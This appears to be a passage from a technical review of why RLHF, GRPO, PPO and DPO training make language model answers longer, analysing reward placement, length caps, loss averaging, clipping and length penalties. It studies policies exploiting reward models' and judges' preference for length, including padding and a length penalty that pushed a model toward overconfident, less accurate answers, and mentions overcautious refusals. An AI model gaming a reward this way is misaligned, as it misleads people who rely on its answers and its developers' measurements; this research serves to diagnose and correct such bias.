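A reward can also affect stopping through the tokens it is attached to. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without a reward model. Their reward measures how much more probable an answer is under the SFT model than under the pretrained model it came from:

r(x, y) = log [π_SFT(y|x) / π_pretrained(y|x)]

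Zhang and colleagues first tried giving each token its own share of the reward, the log ratio of that token's two probabilities. Answers kept getting longer, and their quality fell. The team noticed that almost every token had a non-negative reward, while EOS had no distinctive reward. The non-negative rewards are expected at the start of PPO, when tokens come from the SFT model. The average log ratio is then a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so each extra token adds reward on average.

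They then gave the whole sum as reward at the EOS token, and answer length stopped growing uncontrollably. They attribute this to the policy no longer having an incentive to write excessively long answers.

That can't be the full explanation, because an answer gets the same total reward under both designs. The tokens' log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole answer. The experiments used a discount factor of 1, so the best possible policy is the same too. The change isn't an EOS penalty either, since the formula also applies the full sum at the last token of an answer that reaches the length cap.

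The way PPO assigns credit changed. Suppose every token is worth 0.1, and at token 100 the policy can stop, for a total of 10, or go on to token 200, for a total of 20. Zhang and colleagues set the GAE parameter λ to 0.95. For simplicity, assume the value model predicts zero everywhere.

| Reward placement | Advantage of stopping at token 100 | Advantage of continuing to token 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
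| 0.1 at each token | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Whole sum at the end | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With token rewards, PPO receives the reward for continuing right away. When the rewards are summed and given at the end, stopping earns 10 points immediately, while the 20 points for continuing are 100 steps away and shrink to 0.1. An accurate value model would remove this reversal. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for a while before updating the policy, so the real difference must have been smaller, but an imperfect value model would leave some of it.

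This case supports the weak version of the optimizer explanation. The reward favored length under both designs, but its placement apparently determined whether PPO exploited this bias. However, the evidence is a training curve and a description, not a controlled comparison.

Answers probably still got longer after the fix. For one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates with and without length correction.

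| Model | Ordinary win rate, SFT → PPO | Length-controlled win rate, SFT → PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% → 21.2% | 22.6% → 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.3% → 23.5% | 19.7% → 19.2% |

The ordinary win rates rose by 5 and 9 percentage points, while the length-controlled win rates fell slightly. This suggests that the policies wrote longer answers than the SFT models and that the extra length accounts for the gain. Moving the reward to the end stopped the runaway growth in length, but answers very likely still grew somewhat.

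### The cap in Singhal's experiments

Singhal and colleagues capped answers at 156 tokens in training, but the evaluated WebGPT answers averaged 230. Longer answers would have slowed training, and a run of 200 updates already took about 16 hours.

The evaluated answers averaged 230 tokens with a cap of 256, so at least 74% of them must have been longer than the training cap of 156. A smaller share would give a lower average, even if every answer in it had reached 256 tokens and all the rest had been exactly 156 tokens long. Two of the printed answers, about rolling off the bed and about the magnet, come to a proper end but are also too long for the training cap. They have roughly 175 and 160 words, and every word takes at least one token.

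If the policy behaved similarly in training, about three quarters of its answers were being cut off by the time training ended. Singhal and colleagues don't say this; it is a rough inference from their numbers. The evaluation used held-out questions and a setting that discourages repetition, either of which could have changed the lengths.

The paper doesn't explain how those cut-off answers were scored, although the scoring matters a great deal. The choice of library doesn't settle it either, because the older TRL trainer accepts a reward from any function the user supplies. A fixed score of −1 would be hard to reconcile with the results. The reward rose during training, but with 74% of answers at −1, the finished ones would have needed an average score above 1.1 just to match the SFT model's average of −0.45. The policy's evaluated answers averaged 0.25. A substantial penalty for missing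 EOS would also have pushed the policy to stop before token 156, which it mostly didn't do. Cut-off answers therefore most likely received the reward model's ordinary score, with little or no deduction. Singhal and colleagues released their code, which could confirm or refute this.

If that reading is right, the WebGPT growth has two sources. In the first 156 tokens, PPO could compare answers that stopped with answers that continued, and the reward model's bias toward length favored continuing. The policy generated nothing beyond token 156 during training, so its lower tendency to stop there must have carried over from the earlier positions. On average, at least 74 of the 230 tokens in an evaluated answer lie beyond token 156.

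The reward model is still the most plausible reason the trained model was slow to end its answers, and it scored the long answers in the evaluation higher than the SFT model's answers. But the measured 130-token growth also depends on how training handled the cap. With the same reward model and an effective EOS penalty, most answers might have ended within 156 tokens, which would have limited the growth to about 56 tokens.

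Huang and colleagues' summaries fit this account. Their 53-token cap was also tight, but it came with a penalty for missing it, and their policies learned to finish in time. A cap without a penalty limits the length of the training samples but doesn't teach the policy to stop. The length cap that separates their experiment from Singhal's may therefore have mattered partly because of the penalty.

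On Stack Exchange, the cap was 256 tokens in both training and evaluation. The policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, so practically all of them reached the cap. (The extra token is probably a difference in counting.) Singhal and colleagues write that this policy tends to produce "unboundedly long outputs", and two of the three answers they print plainly break off mid-sentence. The simulated raters still preferred this policy's answers to the SFT model's.

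The Stack Exchange lengths therefore reveal little about how strongly the reward or β affected the policy, because they don't show how long the answers would have been without the cap.

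## Loss averaging, advantage estimation and the choice of algorithm

Reward whitening and a fixed score for unfinished answers can change answer length even if the reward model's scores don't depend on length. The way a training library averages its loss and the way PPO carries the final reward back to earlier tokens can also change it. Most of the evidence on the last two comes from math problems with checkable answers, so it's less clear how much either matters in RLHF.

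### Dividing the loss by answer length

PPO's objective adds up the clipped terms for all the tokens in an answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked five open-source implementations: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divide the sum by the number of tokens in the answer, although the objective doesn't include this division. The researchers suspect it was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Answers vary in length, so the division gives each token in a short answer more weight than each token in a long one.

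Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 200, and all the tokens in an answer share the same advantage.

| Advantage | Weight on each token, 100-token answer | Weight on each token, 200-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +0.010 | +0.005 |
| −1 | −0.010 | −0.005 |

Because the loss is divided by answer length, training adjusts each token of the short answer twice as strongly as each token of the long one. This favors the short answer if both are good, but if both are bad, it suppresses the short answer more and shifts the policy toward the long one.

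Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this with GRPO, which has no value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that replaces the division by answer length with division by a constant.

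Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers on benchmark problems were also much shorter than GRPO's. This fits the prediction, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization. The early growth must also have another cause, since it occurred under both algorithms.

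Developers still get conflicting advice about this setting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, attributes length growth to averaging over all tokens and recommends dividing each answer's loss by its own length. The table compares the options for a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 200.

| Loss divided by | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total weight, short : long |
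| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each answer's length, then number of answers | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 1 : 1 |
| Total tokens in the batch | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 1 : 2 |
| A constant, here 1,000, then number of answers | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 : 2 |

The guide is right that a long answer has more total weight when all tokens count equally, but this isn't an error. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward has one term per token. The guide also says that dividing by answer length fixes the bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove, but Dr. GRPO removes that division.

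Some evidence supports Liu, Chen and colleagues. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that after Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with per-answer averaging, its incorrect answers were much longer than its correct ones. Problem difficulty could explain some of the gap, since harder problems tend to lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

### How λ affects the decision to stop

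Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a related result for PPO with a value model. They assume that the reward arrives only at the last token. Let R be that reward minus the value model's prediction there. GAE carries R back through the answer and shrinks it by a factor of λ at each step, so over T tokens it contributes

R(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

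For λ below 1 and a long answer, this sum is close to R/(1 − λ). The loss has the opposite sign to the advantage, so dividing by T gives

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

This leaves out an error term from changes in the value model's predictions earlier in the answer. With λ at 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20.

| Answer length | Average loss, R = +1 | Average loss, R = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | −0.20 | +0.20 |
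| 200 tokens | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that, because PPO minimizes the loss, it favors short answers when the reward R is positive and long ones when R is negative.

During a PPO update, the sampled answers are fixed and the gradient changes only the probabilities of their tokens. A long answer can therefore have a lower loss without becoming more probable, so the loss values alone don't show that PPO favors long answers. That depends on how much weight PPO puts on stopping compared with continuing.

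Suppose the policy can stop at token 100 or continue to token 200. R is −1 in both cases, and the value model predicts the same value at every token.

| Setting | Weight on stopping at token 100 | Weight on continuing at token 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 1, loss summed | −1 | −1 |
| λ = 1, loss divided by length | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| λ = 0.95, loss summed | −1 | −0.006 |
| λ = 0.95, loss divided by length | −0.010 | −0.00003 |

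With λ at 1 and a summed loss, the two effects cancel on average, so PPO does not systematically change the length. In the other three settings, it discourages stopping more than continuing, so answers grow. If R is +1, the signs reverse and PPO encourages stopping. Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in this example, and a λ below 1 produces the effect even without dividing the loss by length.

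Setting λ to 1, however, makes the error from the value model grow with the length of the answer, and Fatemi and colleagues report slower or unstable training.

The effect also requires the value model to be wrong. If it correctly predicted the failure, R would be zero and PPO would pass nothing back to earlier tokens. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the value model lags because its predictions start near zero and a penalty keeps them close to its earlier ones.

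In the main test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was trained with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, so longer answers brought no extra reward. The answers still got longer, and the loss fell as their length increased.

The loss formula has T in the denominator, so the loss would fall whatever made the answers longer. The researchers call this fall direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth, but it is weaker than that. Better evidence is that answers grew under a constant reward, as the strong version of the optimizer explanation predicts, although this result comes from one training curve on four problems.

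They also tested the opposite case by training the same model on eight math problems that it could sometimes solve. Its answers on the MATH-500 benchmark shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The formula predicts shorter answers here, but rewarding correctness may also have favored them, because the model's correct answers on that benchmark averaged about 3,500 tokens before this training and its incorrect ones about 11,500.

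Dividing an answer's loss by its length halves the weight on each token when the length doubles, and Liu, Chen and colleagues base their argument on this weight. Fatemi and colleagues think Liu, Chen and colleagues misunderstood the division, because the sum of the token terms grows along with the divisor. If every token has the same advantage, the answer's total loss is indeed the same at any length, but the weight on each token still falls as the answer gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues use the same ratio of lengths themselves when they show that, of two correct answers, GRPO usually reinforces the first token of the shorter one more strongly.

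The two papers mostly agree about the direction of the effect but disagree about the remedy. Liu, Chen and colleagues remove the division, while Fatemi and colleagues keep it and add a second phase of training on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the growth in length to GRPO giving every token in an answer equal credit, combined with the division by length. Equal credit can't be enough by itself, because with λ at 1 and a summed loss it favors neither stopping nor continuing. Dr. GRPO also gives every token equal credit, yet it restrained the growth.

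The choice of algorithm can reverse the direction of the change in length. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on unsolvable problems with GRPO, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the answers in a group had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. They suggest that the answers shrank because shorter ones incur less of this penalty.

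### What carries over to RLHF

The unsolvable problems repeatedly produced rewards below the value model's prediction. This is rare in RLHF, because a reward model gives continuous scores and most batches contain answers that score above the prediction as well as below it. Many implementations also center the advantages by subtracting the batch average.

Suppose the reward doesn't depend on length, and answers of 100 and 200 tokens are equally likely to have an advantage of +1 or −1. If λ is 1, dividing by length gives each token a weight of ±0.010 in a short answer and ±0.005 in a long one. Each token of a short answer has more effect on training, but the weights average zero at both lengths, so the division doesn't favor either one.

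*Cliff* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for GRPO, whose advantages sum to zero within each group. It finds that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are already longer than the incorrect ones. In RLHF, the corresponding condition is that high-scoring answers are longer than low-scoring ones, so the explanation again depends on the reward model. Liu, Yin and colleagues, who found in their experiment that GRPO lengthened answers and GSPO shortened them, also think that positive and negative examples roughly balance in GRPO. They consider the bias from dividing by length modest in GRPO and stronger in GSPO.

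However, centering doesn't always remove the effect of λ. In a batch of 100-token answers that all have an R of −1, with λ at 0.95, the average advantage is about −0.20. Subtracting it changes the EOS token's advantage from −1 to −0.80 and the first token's from nearly 0 to about +0.19. Training still discourages the policy from stopping where it did. GRPO avoids this problem because it centers whole answers instead of tokens.

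Rewards could also fall repeatedly below the value model's predictions early in RLHF if the reward model's scores averaged, say, −4 and the value model started near zero. PPO would then discourage stopping until the value model learned to predict the lower scores. Centering the scores before training would prevent most of this. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method used to train the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, which subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt so that rewards started near zero.

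Direct evidence from RLHF is limited. Singhal and colleagues used TRL, one of the five libraries that divide by length, for their PPO run on harmlessness, and the answers didn't get longer. If their version of TRL divided by length, the effect was too weak to overcome a modest preference for short answers.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, answers grew steadily throughout RLHF with standard GRPO. When the reward was rescaled to account for length, they grew at first and then shrank. This suggests that the reward is the main cause, although a reward that discourages length could also hide a lengthening effect of the loss. A cleaner test would keep the reward model, β and λ fixed and change only the divisor in the loss.

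### Clipping and reused answers

PPO usually collects a batch of answers and makes several updates from it. Clipping takes effect only after the first update, once the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the answers.

*ODIN* tested both settings in its RLHF sweep, which started from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and compared scores from a GPT-4 judge at equal average length.

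A smaller clipping range raised those scores by around 2.5 points, equivalent to a net 2.5 more wins per hundred comparisons. Clipping the reward as well made the benefit harder to predict. The improvement supports the weak version of the optimizer explanation, since a more cautious update produced better results with the same reward model.

The researchers expected reused answers to help too, because an older policy should have learned fewer ways to exploit the reward model. They updated the policy on 32 answers at a time and varied how many they collected per round.

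| Answers collected per round | Updates per pass through them | Share from an older policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 1 | 0% |
| 64 | 2 | 50% |
| 256 | 8 | 87.5% |

More reuse instead made long answers more likely, and scores near the original model's length were lower than with fresh answers. *ODIN* offers no tested explanation. Old answers may keep training the policy to continue after it has already become less likely to stop, so its answers grow too long. Fresh answers would show sooner that the extra text had stopped raising the score.

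ReMax, the other algorithm in *ODIN*, has no value model and therefore no λ. Its formula also doesn't include division by length or PPO clipping. A reward model trained to ignore length improved the trade-off between score and length under both ReMax and PPO, so features found only in PPO can't explain the benefit under ReMax.

Clipping can affect length more directly when an algorithm applies it to whole answers. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that on math problems, the standard deviation of a whole answer's log-probability ratio grows with the square root of length, from about 0.3 at 100 tokens to about 3 at 10,000. A fixed clipping range therefore clips long answers more often. Their formula implies that the upper limit they used for the RLOO algorithm would clip about 9% of 100-token answers and 60% of 1,000-token ones.

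Answers under RLOO eventually became extremely long, and much of the added text was filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that clipping had suppressed the negative signal from long incorrect answers. GSPO allows more total change in longer answers, so it clips short ones more often, and answers barely grew longer under it. Ordinary PPO clips each token separately, so it doesn't have this problem in the same form.

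### Preference training without PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) offers a broader comparison because it trains the policy on preference pairs without PPO. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

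loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_SFT(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_SFT(y⁻|x)])

In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model. DPO samples no answers during training and needs no value model, λ or EOS penalty. If answers still get longer with DPO, none of those parts of PPO is necessary for the growth.

Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets, and Hou and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on two sizes of ChatGLM. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

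| Experiment | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT, 7B | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange, 7B | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD, 7B | 59 | 68 | 94 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 255 | 428 | 237 |
| ChatGLM-32B | 306 | 411 | 380 |

DPO lengthened answers in all five cases. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it added less length than PPO. Its increase ranged from about a quarter of PPO's on RLCD to about five sixths on Stack Exchange, where PPO's answers had reached the length limit. On ChatGLM, DPO added more than PPO. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Hou and colleagues report that DPO added 110 tokens and PPO added 75, slightly more than the averages in their table imply.

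In their table, PPO shortened ChatGLM-6B's answers by 18 tokens while raising its score on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark, from 4.58 to 4.90. This contradicts their statement that all their trained models gave longer answers than the SFT models. DPO scored 4.80 with answers 80% longer than PPO's. So PPO can improve a model's score without lengthening its answers.

The ChatGLM comparison doesn't fully test training without a reward model, because Hou and colleagues used theirs to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. They had trained it on data balanced so that, among pairs with similar length differences, the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one. PPO and DPO thus relied on the same reward model but still produced answers of very different lengths on the smaller model. The algorithm may explain the difference, but the pairs chosen for DPO may also have had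 a length imbalance that PPO's own samples didn't.

DPO can also turn a small length difference in the preference data into a large increase in answer length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. The same happened with Reddit summaries, where the preferred ones averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. In both cases a smaller β gave longer answers, as it does with PPO.

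Most of the growth in length came early. In the dialogue experiment, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate judged by GPT-4 peaked at that point, but length kept increasing. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learned to exploit the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler qualities. Singhal and colleagues' reward models showed a similar weakness, so the problem may be that length is easier to learn from preference pairs than subtler qualities are, whether the pairs train a reward model or the policy itself.

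DPO's loss is itself sensitive to length, however, so DPO isn't a neutral control. If training makes every token of a preferred answer about 1% more probable than under the SFT model, the log ratio rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 2 for a 200-token one. The longer answer thus gains twice as much implicit reward from the same change per token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, therefore replaces the sum over tokens with an average. The sum follows from DPO's derivation, which requires the probability of the whole answer, so it isn't a coding mistake like an unintended division in PPO. But some of the extra length under DPO may come from the sum rather than from the preference data.

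## Length penalties and dropping long answers

If a reward model scores longer answers higher, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for every token, or leave the longest answers out of training. Neither method changes the reward model. In some runs these methods shortened answers with little downside, but in others they stopped the reward from rising at all.

### Two formulas for a charge per token

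Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty by the spread of the rewards, while *ODIN* used a constant. For an answer of ℓ tokens with a reward-model score r, the penalized scores are:

Singhal and colleagues: r′ = r + SD · (1 − ℓ/N)

*ODIN*: r′ = r − kℓ

SD is a moving average of the standard deviation of each batch's scores. Singhal and colleagues describe N as a length they don't want PPO to exceed, but the formula is the same above and below N. It expands to r + SD − (SD/N)ℓ. Adding SD to every score doesn't affect the optimal policy, so the formula in effect subtracts SD/N for each token. The two penalties therefore differ only in how the developer sets the amount subtracted per token.

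A charge cancels the reward for length when it equals the slope a, the amount by which the score rises per token. With a charge, the earlier formula for the policy's average length becomes

new mean = μ + (a − k)s²/β

The table uses the earlier WebGPT estimates, with s at 30 and β at 0.04.

| Reward slope a | Charge k | Predicted change in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0054 | 0 | +121 tokens |
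| 0.0054 | 0.0054 | 0 |
| 0.0074 | 0.0054 | +45 tokens |
| 0.0034 | 0.0054 | −45 tokens |

If the slope of reward against length changes by only 0.002 after the developer sets the penalty, the optimal length shifts by 45 tokens. The slope changes because reward usually rises more slowly as answers get longer. Across the WebGPT runs, average reward rose by about 0.0195 per token between 100 and 120 tokens, but by only 0.0028 per token between 120 and 230. A penalty of 0.0195 per token would remove the incentive to lengthen a 100-token answer. On a question that needs 230 tokens, the same penalty would be seven times the slope, and the policy could gain reward by cutting useful content.

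*ODIN* raises a related objection to scaling by the standard deviation. To remove the correlation with length, the penalty has to follow the covariance between reward and length, which shifts as the policy's answers change. The paper instead tunes k as a constant, although a constant can't follow a changing covariance either.

Scaling the length penalty by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores keeps it in proportion if all the scores double. It doesn't help if length starts to explain less of the variation in scores, because the slope of score against length then falls while the SD may stay the same. Singhal and colleagues report that the SD stayed fairly constant during training, so in practice their penalty was nearly fixed too.

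### Results on the three datasets

Singhal and colleagues set N to about the average length of the SFT model's answers, which was 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack Exchange and 50 for RLCD. In separate runs, they dropped every answer more than 24 tokens longer than N and replaced it with a random answer from the same batch, so the policy received neither a reward nor a penalty for the dropped answers.

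Each method worked on only one dataset. In the other four runs the reward didn't increase during training, and the paper gives no lengths or win rates for them. The win rates in the table are against standard PPO.

| Dataset and method | Average length | Reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCD, SFT model | 59 tokens | 4.4 | 37% |
| RLCD, standard PPO | 94 tokens | 5.50 | – |
| RLCD, length penalty | 72 tokens | 5.20 | 44% |
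| WebGPT, SFT model | 100 tokens | −0.45 | 42% |
| WebGPT, standard PPO | 230 tokens | 0.25 | – |
| WebGPT, long answers dropped | 127 tokens | −0.13 | 48% |

On RLCD, the penalty removed almost two thirds of the extra length but only about a quarter of the reward gain. A higher β had reached the same reward with 97 tokens, so the extra 25 tokens weren't necessary for that score. The 44% win rate is still significantly below 50%, though some of that loss may come from the simulated raters' preference for longer answers.

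On WebGPT, dropping long answers removed about four fifths of the extra length, and the win rate of 48% wasn't significantly different from 50%. The evaluated answers averaged 127 tokens, slightly above the cutoff of 124, so many were longer than any answer the policy had learned from.

### Reliance on length or poor tuning

Singhal and colleagues see the failed runs as evidence that length plays a major role in PPO. If most of the available reward comes from length, PPO has little left to learn when a method keeps answers from getting longer. They tried several variants, including a fixed deduction past a length threshold, and saw similar failures.

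Their own results on Stack Exchange are hard to reconcile with the argument that failure measures PPO's reliance on length. More than half of the reward gain there came from something other than length, the highest share of the three datasets, yet both methods failed. On WebGPT, where length explained at least 85% of the gain, dropping long answers worked. If the argument were right, the pattern should be closer to the reverse. The Stack Exchange share is uncertain, but it would have to be badly wrong for the argument to hold.

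The simplest tuning explanation is that the length penalty was too high. We can check this roughly because the slope of score against length equals their within-prompt correlation, times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by s, the standard deviation of the lengths. If SD were the standard deviation of scores within a prompt, the penalty would cancel the slope when N equals s divided by the correlation.

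| Dataset | Correlation | Estimated s | N that cancels the slope | N used | Share of slope cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 30 | 42 | 100 | 42% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 | 32 | 58 | 200 | 29% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 41 | 61 | 50 | 122% |

These shares are probably too low, because SD also includes differences between prompts, which make the penalty larger. Even so, the penalty seems to have been strongest, relative to the slope, on the one dataset where it worked. An excessive penalty could explain the pattern only if differences between prompts tripled the spread of scores on WebGPT and quadrupled it on Stack Exchange, while adding nothing on RLCD.

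If reward still rose somewhat with length on WebGPT after the penalty, PPO could have raised it by writing longer answers. It didn't, and this seems to be due more to unstable training than to a lack of reward to gain. The runs were short, and Singhal and colleagues say that stricter versions of these constraints generally hampered convergence.

The cutoff may have mattered more for dropped answers. If the SFT model's answer lengths were roughly normal, the cutoff would initially have removed about 20% of answers on WebGPT, 25% on Stack Exchange and 36% on RLCD. The method worked on WebGPT, where it would have discarded the smallest share, but the difference between 20% and 25% is too small to be strong evidence.

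Later experiments show that length penalties don't generally prevent learning. *ODIN* tried penalties from 0.00005 to 0.001 per token with PPO and a wider range with ReMax. With both algorithms, the penalty raised the judge's scores at equal answer length, though by less than the paper's own two-headed reward model did. Lamparth and colleagues report that in 2025 Miao and colleagues applied a penalty of the same form as Singhal's, using PPO, three newer models and a different reward model. The penalized policy's win rate fell late in training, which is a different failure from a reward that never rises, and Miao and colleagues traced the fall to overcautious refusals.

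The right strength is also hard to guess in advance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports a sweep of length penalties on math and programming problems, with correctness as the main reward. The best strength varied between methods and models. One method, ALP, multiplies the penalty by the share of sampled answers that are correct, so the penalty is higher on easy problems. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP run solved 24.7% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition math test, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. The run without a penalty solved 19.5% using more than 12,000. But with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalized run or slightly better.

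This evidence makes poor tuning or unstable training the better explanation for Singhal and colleagues' failed runs. Their other results, such as the reward gains at matched length, better support their claim that the reward model is at fault.

A length penalty that trains well can still leave padding in the answers, because it penalizes useful and empty tokens equally. In one example from *ODIN*, the prompt asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained with PPO and a length penalty correctly answered that the sum is 8, then repeated the answer, said it was glad to have helped and offered further assistance. Its response was 69 tokens long, compared with 18 for the policy trained with the two-headed reward model.

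### A penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects that a win rate might not reveal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. This reward model, called Skywork-Llama-8B in the tests by Fein and colleagues, showed only a weak preference for length there.

Lamparth and colleagues deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each penalty strength, with different random seeds. They used GRPO with four answers per prompt, a β of 0.02, a learning rate of 0.00003 and a cap of 256 tokens. Each run trained a small added set of parameters for 600 updates on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

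They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also had to state how likely the answer was to be correct.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
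| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At 8 points, the changes are statistically significant in every row except MMLU. In a separate test, there was no clear trend in how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

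Accuracy and confidence did not change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty led the policy to seek reward through confidence instead of length. Hedging adds tokens, and other studies have found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones. A policy that stops hedging therefore gets a smaller length penalty and may also get a higher score.

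The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The hedging account doesn't explain the drop in accuracy very well, since removing a hedge doesn't make an answer false. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider it unlikely. They also didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training.

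The strength of the penalty also matters. Without one, answers grew by only 12 tokens. Deducting 4 points per 100 tokens more than cancelled that growth, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell at 8 points, which left answers 22 tokens shorter than at the start. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear result at 4 points to having only four seeds, but it would also be expected if moderate penalties are fairly safe and excessive ones aren't. The size of the loss at 8 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

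### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Developers usually test a correction for length bias by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after applying the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it to another feature. This is because the optimal policy depends on the SFT model as well as the reward, and the test set contains no information about the SFT model.

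The proof describes each answer by three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated on the test set, so the correction looks perfect there.

During training, however, removing the reward for length also changes whatever tends to accompany length in the SFT model's answers. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the average of any other feature changes by

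−(correlation of that feature with length) / β

The table applies this to four SFT models, with β at 1.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence shifts and quality falls |
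| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed from them must also be the same, even if the graders know each answer's true quality. If longer answers contain more hedging, length and confidence are negatively correlated, and confidence rises when the reward for length is removed. Confidence moved in the same direction in the GRPO experiment.

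The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the SFT model. If they do, and β is known, developers can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the SFT model rarely produces.

A second experiment shows the problem with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers per prompt. The correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it, so it is in effect a length penalty whose size varies with length. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the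 correlation changed from positive to negative for three models. Only comparisons within a prompt affect which answer is chosen, so a developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would have wrongly thought the bias was nearly gone.

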